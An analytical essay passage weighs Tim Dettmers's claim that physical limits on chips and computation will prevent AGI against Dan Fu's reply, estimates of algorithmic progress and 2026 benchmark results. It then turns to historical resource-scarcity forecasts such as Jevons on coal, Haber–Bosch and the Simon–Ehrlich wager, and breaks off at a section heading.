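In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers asks readers to judge forecasts by "the physical reality of computation". In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that most people treat scaling and better hardware as abstract ideas. A chip has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes energy and time. His example is the cache, which is memory built into the processor. Larger caches are slower because parts of them are further from the arithmetic circuits. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the energy and time needed for arithmetic, but they do less to reduce the energy and time needed to move data.

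The difference is large. Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2014 that multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 3.7 picojoules and fetching one such number from a separate memory chip took about 640. The delay matters as much as the energy. Take a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), stored at 16 bits each, or 60 gigabytes in all. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 60 gigabytes and perform about two operations per parameter. On an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, this takes

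reading: 60 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 18 milliseconds

arithmetic: 6 × 10^10 ÷ 10^15 = 0.06 milliseconds.

The arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators avoid most of this waste by serving about 300 users at once, so that the chip uses each number it reads for all of them. But a new chip with twice the arithmetic capacity and the same memory would not answer any of those users faster.

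Dettmers argues that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. He attributes the gains since then to features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, faster memory and shorter number formats. Each halving of the format, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, can double the work a chip does per second, but only two more halvings are possible after 4 bits.

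Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rose linearly only as compute grew exponentially. In the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a language model's prediction error falls with the 0.05 power of training compute, so halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

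Developers can afford exponentially growing computing needs as long as chips improve exponentially too. Suppose each step forward takes ten times as much computing as the last, and the first costs $10 million. If chips become ten times cheaper to use between steps, every step costs $10 million. If they stop improving, the fourth step costs $10 billion and the sixth $1 trillion. Dettmers thinks developers are now in the second situation, and in December 2025 he expected scaling to last one or perhaps two more years.

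His definition of AGI also requires physical work. He expects robots to face the same rising costs, with the added difficulty that experience in the physical world is slow and expensive to collect. Requiring physical work makes his claim that AGI "will not happen" easier to defend than it would be for a system that does only cognitive work.

Some readers discussing the essay in a thread copied on frontpage accepted much of the reasoning but thought "never" was too strong. One pointed out that developers can link more chips together even if each chip stays the same. Another read Dettmers as arguing only that current hardware and trends will not lead to AGI, and expected him to concede the point if someone found a very different architecture. On that reading, the essay's title claims more than his evidence about present methods supports.

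### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and what replaced them

Two regularities made chips improve so fast in the twentieth century. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It does not cover how much power they use. That was the subject of Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

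P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of what it was, C and V can also fall to 0.7, and f can rise by a factor of 1.4. The power per transistor falls to about 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or roughly half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the chip holds twice as many, each 40 per cent faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

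This stopped in the mid-2000s, because transistors leak too much current when the voltage gets very low. With V fixed, the same shrinkage leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat from each square centimetre. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer run them all faster without overheating it. They turned to chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and then to circuits designed for the particular arithmetic of AI.

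Nvidia's specifications show the resulting progress. The last column gives the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit FLOP/s | Power | FLOP per joule | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 300 W | 7 × 10^10 | about 30 |
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 300 W | 4.2 × 10^11 | about 140 |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 400 W | 7.8 × 10^11 | about 150 |
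| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | about 300 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.2 × 10^15 | 1,000 W | 2.2 × 10^12 | about 280 |

The sixfold jump from the P100 to the V100 came mostly from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, the kind of feature Dettmers has in mind. From the V100 to the B200, work per joule rose about fivefold in seven years, or 27 per cent a year, but power per chip also more than tripled. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds more generally that GPU gains have tended to come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike the gains in ordinary processors when Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held.

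Manufacturers have also run into a limit on chip size. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, an area engineers call the reticle limit. Nvidia got around it in the B200 by joining two large pieces of silicon. Each piece performs about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, only about 14 per cent more than an H100. In *The Reticle Limit*, Anderson (2026) calculates that a recent gain the industry advertised as thirtyfold is about eighteenfold without a one-time accounting trick, and that the underlying hardware improved by 47 per cent. This is one former chip-industry worker's analysis, but it shows how much an advertised multiple can depend on what is being compared.

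Whether performance per dollar peaked around 2018 depends on the measure. A V100 cost roughly $10,000 and an H100 roughly $30,000. At those prices, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar did not peak, but rose about 2.6-fold in five years. Memory speed per dollar rose by only about a quarter, which is much closer to what Dettmers describes. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covered several hundred older GPUs, found that arithmetic per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. From the V100 to the H100, doubling took about three and a half years. Chips are improving unevenly and more slowly than they used to, but that doesn't establish his stronger claim that they will no longer improve in any meaningful way.

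Estimates of how much chips can still improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2021 analysis by the writer Veedrac, who thought that engineers could still pack 20 to 100 times as many transistors into a given area, depending on whether they learned to stack silicon cheaply. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the further gain from chips at about a hundredfold with current types of technology and about a millionfold if engineers approached the Landauer limit. Nobody has a plan for manufacturing chips that would achieve the larger gain. Some proposals would avoid the memory problem altogether. In comments on Dettmers's essay (2025), a reader objected that he had left out memristors, components that store a number as an electrical resistance and can do arithmetic where the number is stored. No developer has trained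 a leading model on memristors, so they remain only a possibility.

### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within days in an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu also leads work at the company Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. He accepted that hardware has limits but argued that developers are far from reaching them. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and chips that run finished models often use less than 10 per cent.

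One of Fu's examples, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, is easy to check. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developers reported about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, for the main stage of training. That comes to 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, which is 17 per cent of the chip's maximum for 8-bit numbers and 34 per cent of its maximum for 16-bit numbers. Utilisation therefore looks low partly because shorter number formats have raised the theoretical maximum faster than developers can use it. If memory limits the chips, as Dettmers says, better programs may close only part of the gap between actual and maximum speed.

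Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 20 to 70 per cent as the usual range of utilisation for training. A developer who raised utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent and then doubled the speed again with 4-bit numbers would gain a factor of four. That is a large gain, but it would replace only about one year of growth in training compute, which has been increasing about fourfold a year. Utilisation can never exceed 100 per cent, so gains from raising it also run out. Fu's answer to the claim that developers are at the limit now is good, but it is weaker against the claim that a limit exists.

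His other main point is that judging progress by the latest release underestimates what existing hardware can do. Developers trained the models that people were using in late 2025 on hardware that was already old, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had hardly begun to have an effect. This is a good reason not to read much into a disappointing year. But larger clusters are an increase in supply, so they would not be available if supply stopped growing.

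Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* Dettmers again stressed the movement of data between memory and processor, and Fu again stressed the unused capacity. They agreed on more than their essays' titles suggest, particularly that current systems are already useful. Fu said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had become good enough to help write kernels, which he regards as among the hardest programming jobs. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. If agents can do this work, they can help find the efficiency gains that Fu expects.

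Dettmers's own laboratory has since produced some of those gains. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, describes leaving an agent alone to optimise his group's software for Apple computers. The result ran a model with 35 billion parameters at 450 tokens a second while storing each parameter in 1.5 bits on average, a tenth of the usual memory. He also says the software can run a model of 125 billion parameters on a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes, which fits the arithmetic:

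125 × 10^9 × 1.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 23.4 gigabytes.

He made these claims about his own software just before its release. They do not contradict his essay, because a 1.5-bit format leaves almost no room for further halving. But he also writes that research that once took a year now takes weeks or days, and that it is wrong to think the future belongs to whoever has the most GPUs. Someone who believes ideas from small laboratories matter this much has less reason to think a hardware shortage will stop progress.

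### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If it triples every year, a result that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years ago takes 10^25 today on the same chips. Dettmers's argument about hardware cannot rule out such gains, so their size matters.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most frequently cited estimate. Based on more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, an improvement of roughly three times a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to fourteen months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

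Researchers rarely retrain old designs to measure progress directly, because it is expensive. Ho and colleagues inferred it by fitting an equation to published results. In simplified form it is

error = A ÷ (N × g^t)^a + B ÷ (D × h^t)^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the year. The growth factors g and h say how much further each parameter and each piece of data goes with every year of better methods. If g is 1.5, a model with 100 parameters performs next year as one with 150 would perform this year. The researchers chose the values that best matched the recorded errors, and worked out from them how much compute later methods save.

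Progress in algorithms is hard to measure because newer models are usually larger as well. If a model from 2023 is much better than one from 2019 and used a thousand times the compute, many combinations of scale and method could explain the difference. Small recent models and large old ones help to separate the two, but there are few of them. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Over ten years, six times a year compounds to about 60 million and 50 times a year to about 10^17, so extrapolations from these numbers deserve little confidence.

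Estimates are often higher for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what a leading model has already done. Aaron Scher argued in a forum post of December 2025 that this compute might fall by as much as a factor of 60 each year. The developer of a smaller model can train it on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and can copy methods that others found by expensive trial and error. Part of the saving therefore comes from compute that other developers have already used. Catch-up progress would soon end if the leading models stopped improving.

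Measured progress in algorithms may also depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. The largest part of the remaining gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

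Suppose a new method needs a tenth as much compute as an older one in a small run and a thousandth as much in a large run. Its measured advantage grows a hundredfold as developers move from small runs to large ones, even if the method stays the same. If their budgets stop growing, this part of the gain stops growing too. A developer with a fixed power supply might therefore see algorithms improve at less than the historically measured rate.

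An efficiency gain can shift a shortage from one input to another. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, save compute by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that a model using one in eight parameters needs about three times as much data per active parameter to make the best use of its compute, and one using one in thirty-two needs about six times as much. This tradeoff helps a developer who has plenty of text and is short of electricity, but may not help one who has already used most of the available text.

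None of this shows where algorithmic gains must end. Forethought estimates that better software could multiply what a given amount of compute achieves by about 10^12, possibly more. Developers would take about 25 years to achieve that gain if efficiency tripled each year, and about 15 if it grew sixfold. The estimate is speculative because it covers methods that nobody has invented. *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a reply to an earlier essay by Dettmers, describes an algorithm so efficient that even an extremely slow computer could outperform people with it, but argues that it probably doesn't exist, since neither evolution nor human researchers have found it. The range between that algorithm and present methods is enormous, and physics gives little guidance about how much of it is achievable.

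### Ten years on a fixed power supply

Under the earlier assumptions about H100s, a site that draws one gigawatt throughout the coming decade would perform about 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If nothing improves, it would perform about 7.4 × 10^28 FLOP over the ten years.

Now suppose that efficiency doubles every year, through any mixture of better chips and better algorithms. If the site does 1 unit of work in the first year, it does 2 in the second and 512 in the tenth, which is about half of the ten-year total of 1,023 units. Measured in FLOP at today's efficiency, that total is about 7.6 × 10^30, more than a hundred times what the site would do on the same electricity without the improvements.

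The sceptic's best reply is that the doubling will not last. The next table uses the example of a task that would take 10^30 FLOP at today's efficiency, a figure chosen only for illustration. It shows how long the site would need to finish that task if the doubling stopped at various points.

| Number of yearly doublings | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 135 years |
| Two | 35 years |
| Five | 8.2 years |
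| No stop | 7.1 years |

If Dettmers is right that hardware has little room left to improve, and algorithms stall too, the second row is closest to his view. A project that takes thirty-five years is hardly practical. But five doublings, a total gain of only 32-fold, would remove most of the difficulty. Algorithms could supply that gain in a little over three years at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. At half that rate on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7 times a year, it would take six and a half years.

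The calculation treats a better method as equal to more compute, which is not always true. A task may need more memory or data than the site has, and an improvement that helps with today's tasks may do nothing for the abilities AI still lacks. The calculation also assumes that somebody keeps buying better chips as they appear. But it holds the power supply fixed, so a permanent limit on electricity alone would not be enough to prevent AGI.

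### Dettmers's forecast and the results of 2026

Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling extends to the end of 2027, so results from 2026 can only show whether progress was already slowing. It was not slowing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's trend for the leading models since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

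A steady rise on this index fits part of Dettmers's argument. He expects linear progress as long as developers can keep multiplying their resources, and in 2026 they were still adding chips and power very quickly. Continued progress at this pace through 2027 and beyond would cast doubt on his forecast, and much more so if growth in compute had already slowed.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly. The test gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent for leading models when it released it in March 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model of that name reached 30.2 per cent in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around the model,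 and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that uses OpenAI's methods for managing what the model keeps in view.

The last comparison is the most relevant to efficiency, because the same model did far better without any new training. But software that helps on one test may not help on others. Scores on a new benchmark can also rise quickly partly because developers worked hard on it, and much of the rise in both measures could have come from larger training runs.

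AI agents have been less impressive at open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally done the projects rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure a trend, but they show how a system can do very well on defined problems and still fall short of the cognitive work that people do.

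Neither the index nor ARC-AGI-3 tests physical work, such as repairing a roof or caring for a patient. Dettmers's definition of AGI includes such work, so even perfect scores on both would not establish that AGI has arrived. The 2026 results do count against the idea that AI had already stopped improving when he wrote, and they are much more relevant to AGI in the cognitive sense than any shortage of robots.

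### When efficiency raises total use

Efficiency reduces the resources each task needs, but it can increase the total used. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this rebound effect for coal in 1865. If an operator halves the electricity needed for an AI answer and lowers the price to match, customers will ask for more answers. Total electricity use falls by a quarter if they ask for 1.5 times as many, but rises by half if they ask for three times as many.

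AI seems to be closer to the second case. TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI Predictions Scored Two Years Later* (2026) reports that total spending on AI is rising while the cost of each unit collapses, and calls this a textbook example. But the evidence is less clear, because models have become better as well as cheaper. People may be buying more answers because they are more useful, and might have bought more even at the old price. Either way, we shouldn't expect more efficient chips to reduce the total electricity that data centres use.

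The rebound effect therefore weakens the case that efficiency will relieve environmental strain, but it does much less to support the claim that AGI will never be built. A developer that gets twice as much from each kilowatt-hour and then buys more kilowatt-hours ends up with more than twice as much effective computing. If a government or a shortage holds the total supply of power fixed, electricity use cannot rebound, and the whole efficiency gain goes into more computing.

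Cheaper and better AI could slow a developer down by attracting customers, who compete with researchers for the same machines. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* in March 2026 that an H100 chip was worth more than it had been three years earlier, although older chips normally lose value. If better software doubles what a chip can earn by serving customers, a company that reserves the chip for training gives up twice as much revenue. But the company also earns more from every chip it does not reserve, and can use that money to pay for the training.

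## What past predictions of shortage show

The usual reply to this argument is that innovation has always overcome such limits, a claim readers can check against history. Several famous forecasts of shortage did fail. But some of the forecasters were more careful than their reputations suggest, and the remedies often took decades to arrive.

### Coal, nitrogen and oil

Jevons described the rebound effect in *The Coal Question* (1865), a book mainly about the future of British coal. Britain mined about 84 million tons in 1861, and Jevons put the growth in output at 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, miners would have had to dig up

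84 × 1.035^100 ≈ 2,600 million tons

in 1961 alone. He did not expect them to manage it. He argued that ever deeper mines would make coal more expensive, and that Britain would lose its industrial lead to countries with easier coal. Jason Crawford, in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, notes that Jevons saw no relief in other fuels, imports or greater efficiency. Jevons knew about petroleum but thought its supply even more limited than that of coal.

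British coal output peaked in 1913 at about 287 million tons, so Jevons was right that its growth would end, and Britain lost its lead. But the country kept getting richer because oil and gas replaced coal. After the North Sea discoveries, it became a net exporter of energy in the 1980s and 1990s. The change was slow. Drillers had struck oil in Pennsylvania six years before Jevons's book, but oil did not overtake coal in Britain's energy supply until the early 1970s.

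In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that wheat-eating nations would run short of bread by about 1931. Farmers were running out of new land for wheat, and higher yields needed nitrogen fertiliser, much of which came from finite nitrate deposits in Chile. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but crops cannot use it in that form. Crookes said chemists would have to find a way to convert it into fertiliser, so his speech was also a call for research.

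Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure to make ammonia, the starting point for fertiliser:

N₂ + 3 H₂ → 2 NH₃.

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the German company BASF then developed a cheaper catalyst and reactors strong enough for the process. They opened the first factory in 1913, 15 years after Crookes's speech. Fertiliser made by the Haber–Bosch process now helps grow food for nearly half the world's population.

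Forecasts that oil would run out began early and were often wrong. Crawford quotes the state geologist of Pennsylvania, who in 1885 called oil "a temporary and vanishing phenomenon". In 1909 the US Geological Survey warned that American output would reach zero by about 1935, and it repeated the warning for almost twenty years. Then companies found huge fields in Oklahoma, Texas and the Middle East.

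A later forecast did much better and still looked correct in 2005, but new extraction methods then reversed the decline it had predicted. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970 and then decline. It peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Starting in the early 1980s, the Texas producer George Mitchell tried to extract gas from shale, a rock that holds it tightly, by pumping in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock. His engineers found a cheap way to do this in the late 1990s. Other companies combined this technique, called fracking, with horizontal drilling and used it to extract oil. American oil output passed its 1970 record in 2018, and Crawford gives the 2024 total as 4.8 billion barrels, an all-time high.

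If a shortage of power or chips held AI back for as long as oil took to replace coal in Britain, it would delay AGI by a century but not prevent it.

These remedies also created problems, because overcoming a source limit can put more pressure on a sink. Fertiliser washes into rivers and depletes the oxygen in coastal waters, and burning oil adds carbon dioxide to the air. Crawford mentions that fears for the elephant, whose tusks supplied billiard balls and piano keys, drove a search for substitutes that helped to create the plastics industry. So the plastic waste that sceptics cite as a limit is partly a result of overcoming an earlier one.

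### How high prices end a shortage

When a resource gets scarce, its price rises. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, the economist Julian Simon expected people to respond by using less, looking for new supplies, inventing or discovering substitutes, and recycling. He thought these responses would eventually push the price below its starting point.

They take time, and economists measure how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If elasticity is constant at e and only a share s of the usual supply remains, the price has to rise by a factor of

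s^(−1/e)

before buyers want no more than there is. Suppose a tenth of the supply disappears, so that s is 0.9. In the first year buyers have few alternatives, and e might be 0.1. The price then rises to 0.9^(−10), or almost three times its old level. If e reaches 0.5 once people have replaced their equipment, the price falls back to 0.9^(−2), only 23 per cent above where it started, even without any new supply.

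High prices also increase how much of a resource counts as available. Many predictions of shortage use proven reserves, the deposits that companies know about and can extract at a profit with current technology. If copper costs $9,000 a tonne to extract from a deposit, the deposit is not a reserve when copper sells for $7,000, but it becomes one at $10,000. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that, and reserves are now close to 1,000 million tonnes.

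Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), by Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, defends Simon's account but limits it to places with property rights, the rule of law and freedom to trade. If a government fixes the price of electricity below its cost, for example, a shortage doesn't make building a power station more profitable.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

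Simon's most famous opponent was Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. That decade had serious famines, but none on that scale, and the world death rate fell. Simon challenged him to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year, and to bet that their prices would rise faster than inflation.

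Ehrlich accepted, together with John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and put $200 on each. The bet ran from 29 September 1980 to 29 September 1990. Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts of metal cost more than $1,000 at the end, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade. The same quantities of metal cost $1,003.93 at the end of it, according to Cato Unbound, so their price in ordinary dollars had hardly moved. To keep up with inflation of about 58 per cent, it would have had to reach $1,580. Ehrlich's group therefore owed

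$1,580.00 − $1,003.93 = $576.07,

and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for that amount. In real terms the basket had become 36 per cent cheaper. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) gives the fall as more than 50 per cent, perhaps because the cheque was for 57.6 per cent of the original stake. But that amount was in 1990 dollars, which were worth much less than those of 1980.

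The real prices of all five metals fell. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) puts the fall at more than 60 per cent for tin and tungsten and around 20 per cent for copper. Nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper, and both would have counted in Ehrlich's favour if the bet had ended a year earlier.

### The same bet in other decades

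Later researchers asked who would have won if the two men had bet at other times.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Real price of the basket over 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | The same over 84 twenty-five-year periods | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Our World in Data | Real price of each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | About even |
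| HumanProgress | Hours of work needed to buy the basket, over 110 ten-year periods to 2019 | Simon wins 54.2% |
| HumanProgress | The same, leaving out years when the United States was at war | Simon wins 69.9% |

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, concluded that Simon won mainly by luck. The decade of the real bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich in the series. On average, Ehrlich would have gained 12.8 per cent on a ten-year bet. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the metals as an investment portfolio and also found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose it carefully.

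The 61.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Periods that start in consecutive years share nine of their ten years, so the 99 results contain only about ten separate decades, and tossing a coin ten times could easily produce six wins.

The terms of the bet also favour Ehrlich when prices swing widely without any trend. Suppose he puts $200 on each of two metals, and one doubles in real price while the other halves. His holdings are then worth $400 and $100, a total of $500, which is 25 per cent more than he started with. If the first metal halves in price over the next decade and the second doubles, both return to their original prices, but a new bet of $200 on each gains him another 25 per cent. Simon could lose every such bet even if neither metal became permanently scarcer.

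A single metal can decide the result of the bet. Neil Shah reports in *Tungsten*, an investment research note, that the benchmark tungsten price outside China has risen from a five-year average of about $300 a unit to about $3,000 in 2026, partly because China exports less. A $200 stake at the old price would now be worth $2,000, so Ehrlich would gain $1,800 on tungsten before inflation. He could lose at most $800 on the other four metals combined.

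HumanProgress favours Simon because it uses time prices, the hours of work needed to buy something. If a metal goes from $10 to $20 a kilogram while hourly pay goes from $5 to $20, its time price falls from two hours to one. Between 1900 and 2019 the time price of the basket fell by 87 per cent for American blue-collar workers. But the basket's price in ordinary dollars rose about thirtyfold, roughly in line with consumer prices, so nearly all of that fall came from higher pay. Time prices are a good measure of what people can afford, but they give little evidence of whether metals are getting harder to find.

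The wager's outcome changes again over longer periods. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that an index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980, although copper and chromium had become more expensive. Of the five metals in the wager, only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900. Kirchner says Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet that began in 1900.

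### What a price bet measures

A rise in metal prices does not by itself show that the Earth is running out of metal. Kiel and colleagues list many causes besides scarcity, including recessions, cartels, speculation and political trouble in mining countries. The price of tin rose by 46.5 per cent during 2025 after what S&P Global describes as a supply squeeze. The World Bank expects base metal prices to rise slightly in 2026 and 2027, and points to mine accidents and China's cap on aluminium production.

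The better evidence for Simon is that prices stayed roughly level while production grew. Our World in Data reports that the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel. If miners had been close to exhausting either metal, they could hardly have increased production so much without a large and lasting rise in price.

Who would have won such bets matters little for AI. Copper is such a small part of a data centre's cost that a price rise of 12.8 per cent in a decade, Ehrlich's average gain, would barely change that cost. Rising prices would support the claim that AGI will never be built only if they became too high for any developer to pay and kept rising faster than developers could find substitutes.

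A bet on metals also cannot test a limit that has no price. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on 15 environmental and social trends, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he thought the fair test was how well people lived. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak judged in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead in the first decade on the trends that could be measured satisfactorily. So although Simon won the bet about sources, he would probably have lost this one, which dealt largely with sinks.

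### Failures missing from the record

Writers who defend the innovation view choose their examples from failed predictions of shortage. They could also look at shortages that people did not overcome, but these leave less evidence. The Norse settlers in Greenland disappeared in the fifteenth century and left no account of why, and historians still argue over how much to blame conflict, the colder climate and the fall in trade.

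Crawford does give examples of real exhaustion. Prehistoric hunters wiped out many large animals, and the Romans appear to have used up silphium, a plant they valued as food, perfume and medicine. He observes that the best examples are very old, and takes this as a sign that people have become better at solving such problems. That seems right for single materials, but the pattern is weaker evidence about rare failures that could bring down an entire industrial society, because industrial societies have existed for only about 250 years.

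People in a surviving industrial society will always find that past shortages did not destroy it. Suppose each of ten shortages had a 10 per cent chance of ending industrial civilisation. It would survive all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and its historians would then see the same perfect record as if there had never been any danger.

A perfect record also supports a weaker forecast than "always" suggests, even if nobody has left out any failures. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate future success from past success. After ten successes out of ten, it gives

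(10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 10 + 1) ≈ 52 per cent

as the chance that the next ten attempts will all succeed. The rule treats every limit as equally hard and assumes no other knowledge, so it is too crude for real forecasting. But it shows how far "people have always managed so far" is from "people will always manage".

Abandoned and delayed technologies are also easy to leave out. Bosch, who had succeeded with fertiliser, later spent enormous sums of his company's money on making petrol from coal because he expected oil to run short. Crawford judges that Bosch achieved little beyond helping the Nazis prolong the war. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion plant yet supplies a power grid. Airlines flew passengers on Concorde at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced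 it.

Concorde is the most useful of these examples for a sceptic, because the technology worked. It burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, and its noise kept it from flying at full speed over most land, so few routes were profitable. AGI could likewise be possible but too expensive to build or run. But Concorde had to compete with cheaper ways to cross the Atlantic, whereas a machine that could do nearly all cognitive work would compete with human workers, whose wages are a much larger market than transatlantic travel.

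### Harder deposits and harder research

The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, argues that people use the easiest deposits first, so past ease of extraction is a poor guide to the future. Crawford reports, for example, that copper ores contained 12 per cent copper or more in the eighteenth century and less than 1 per cent by the end of the twentieth. Even if miners recover all the copper, they need about 8 tonnes of ore to get a tonne of it at 12 per cent, 100 tonnes at 1 per cent and 1,000 tonnes at 0.1 per cent.

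Crawford's argument holds up well for the past. Miners now move 16 times as much rock for each unit of copper as in 1900, but they have also become about 16 times as efficient, so the price has stayed mostly flat. Murphy responds that efficiency has limits. LED lamps give about ten times as much light per watt as old-fashioned bulbs, but physics permits only about another threefold improvement. He adds that nobody has identified a new source of energy in the past 50 years, and that one discovery as large as fossil fuels does not guarantee another.

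His point about lighting is hard to dispute, but limits matter sooner for some technologies than for others. AI chips are still very far from the Landauer limit, although engineers may never close most of that gap. Substitution also does not require a new source of energy. Solar panels and nuclear reactors use sources that scientists identified long ago, and solar panels have become far cheaper since the 1970s.

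Research may face a similar limit. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers needed to achieve it. Keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher had halved about every 13 years, so steady progress required doubling the number of researchers over the same period.

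Since population will probably stop growing this century, the number of researchers cannot keep doubling for long. Suppose it stays fixed. In Bloom and co-authors' data, the economy's efficiency rose by about 1.65 per cent a year while progress per researcher fell by about 5 per cent. Each 1 per cent gain therefore made the next about 3 per cent harder. If A is efficiency, starting at 1, and it grows at a rate of 1.65 per cent ÷ A³, then after t years

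A = (1 + 3 × 0.0165 × t)^(1/3).

After a century, efficiency would be 1.8 times its present level, compared with 5.2 times if growth continued at the old rate. The reply that innovation will solve the problem "as before" overlooks the growing number of people needed to innovate at the old speed. The same calculation also counts against the claim that artificial general intelligence will never be built, since progress slows but doesn't stop.

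### When a sink needs a law

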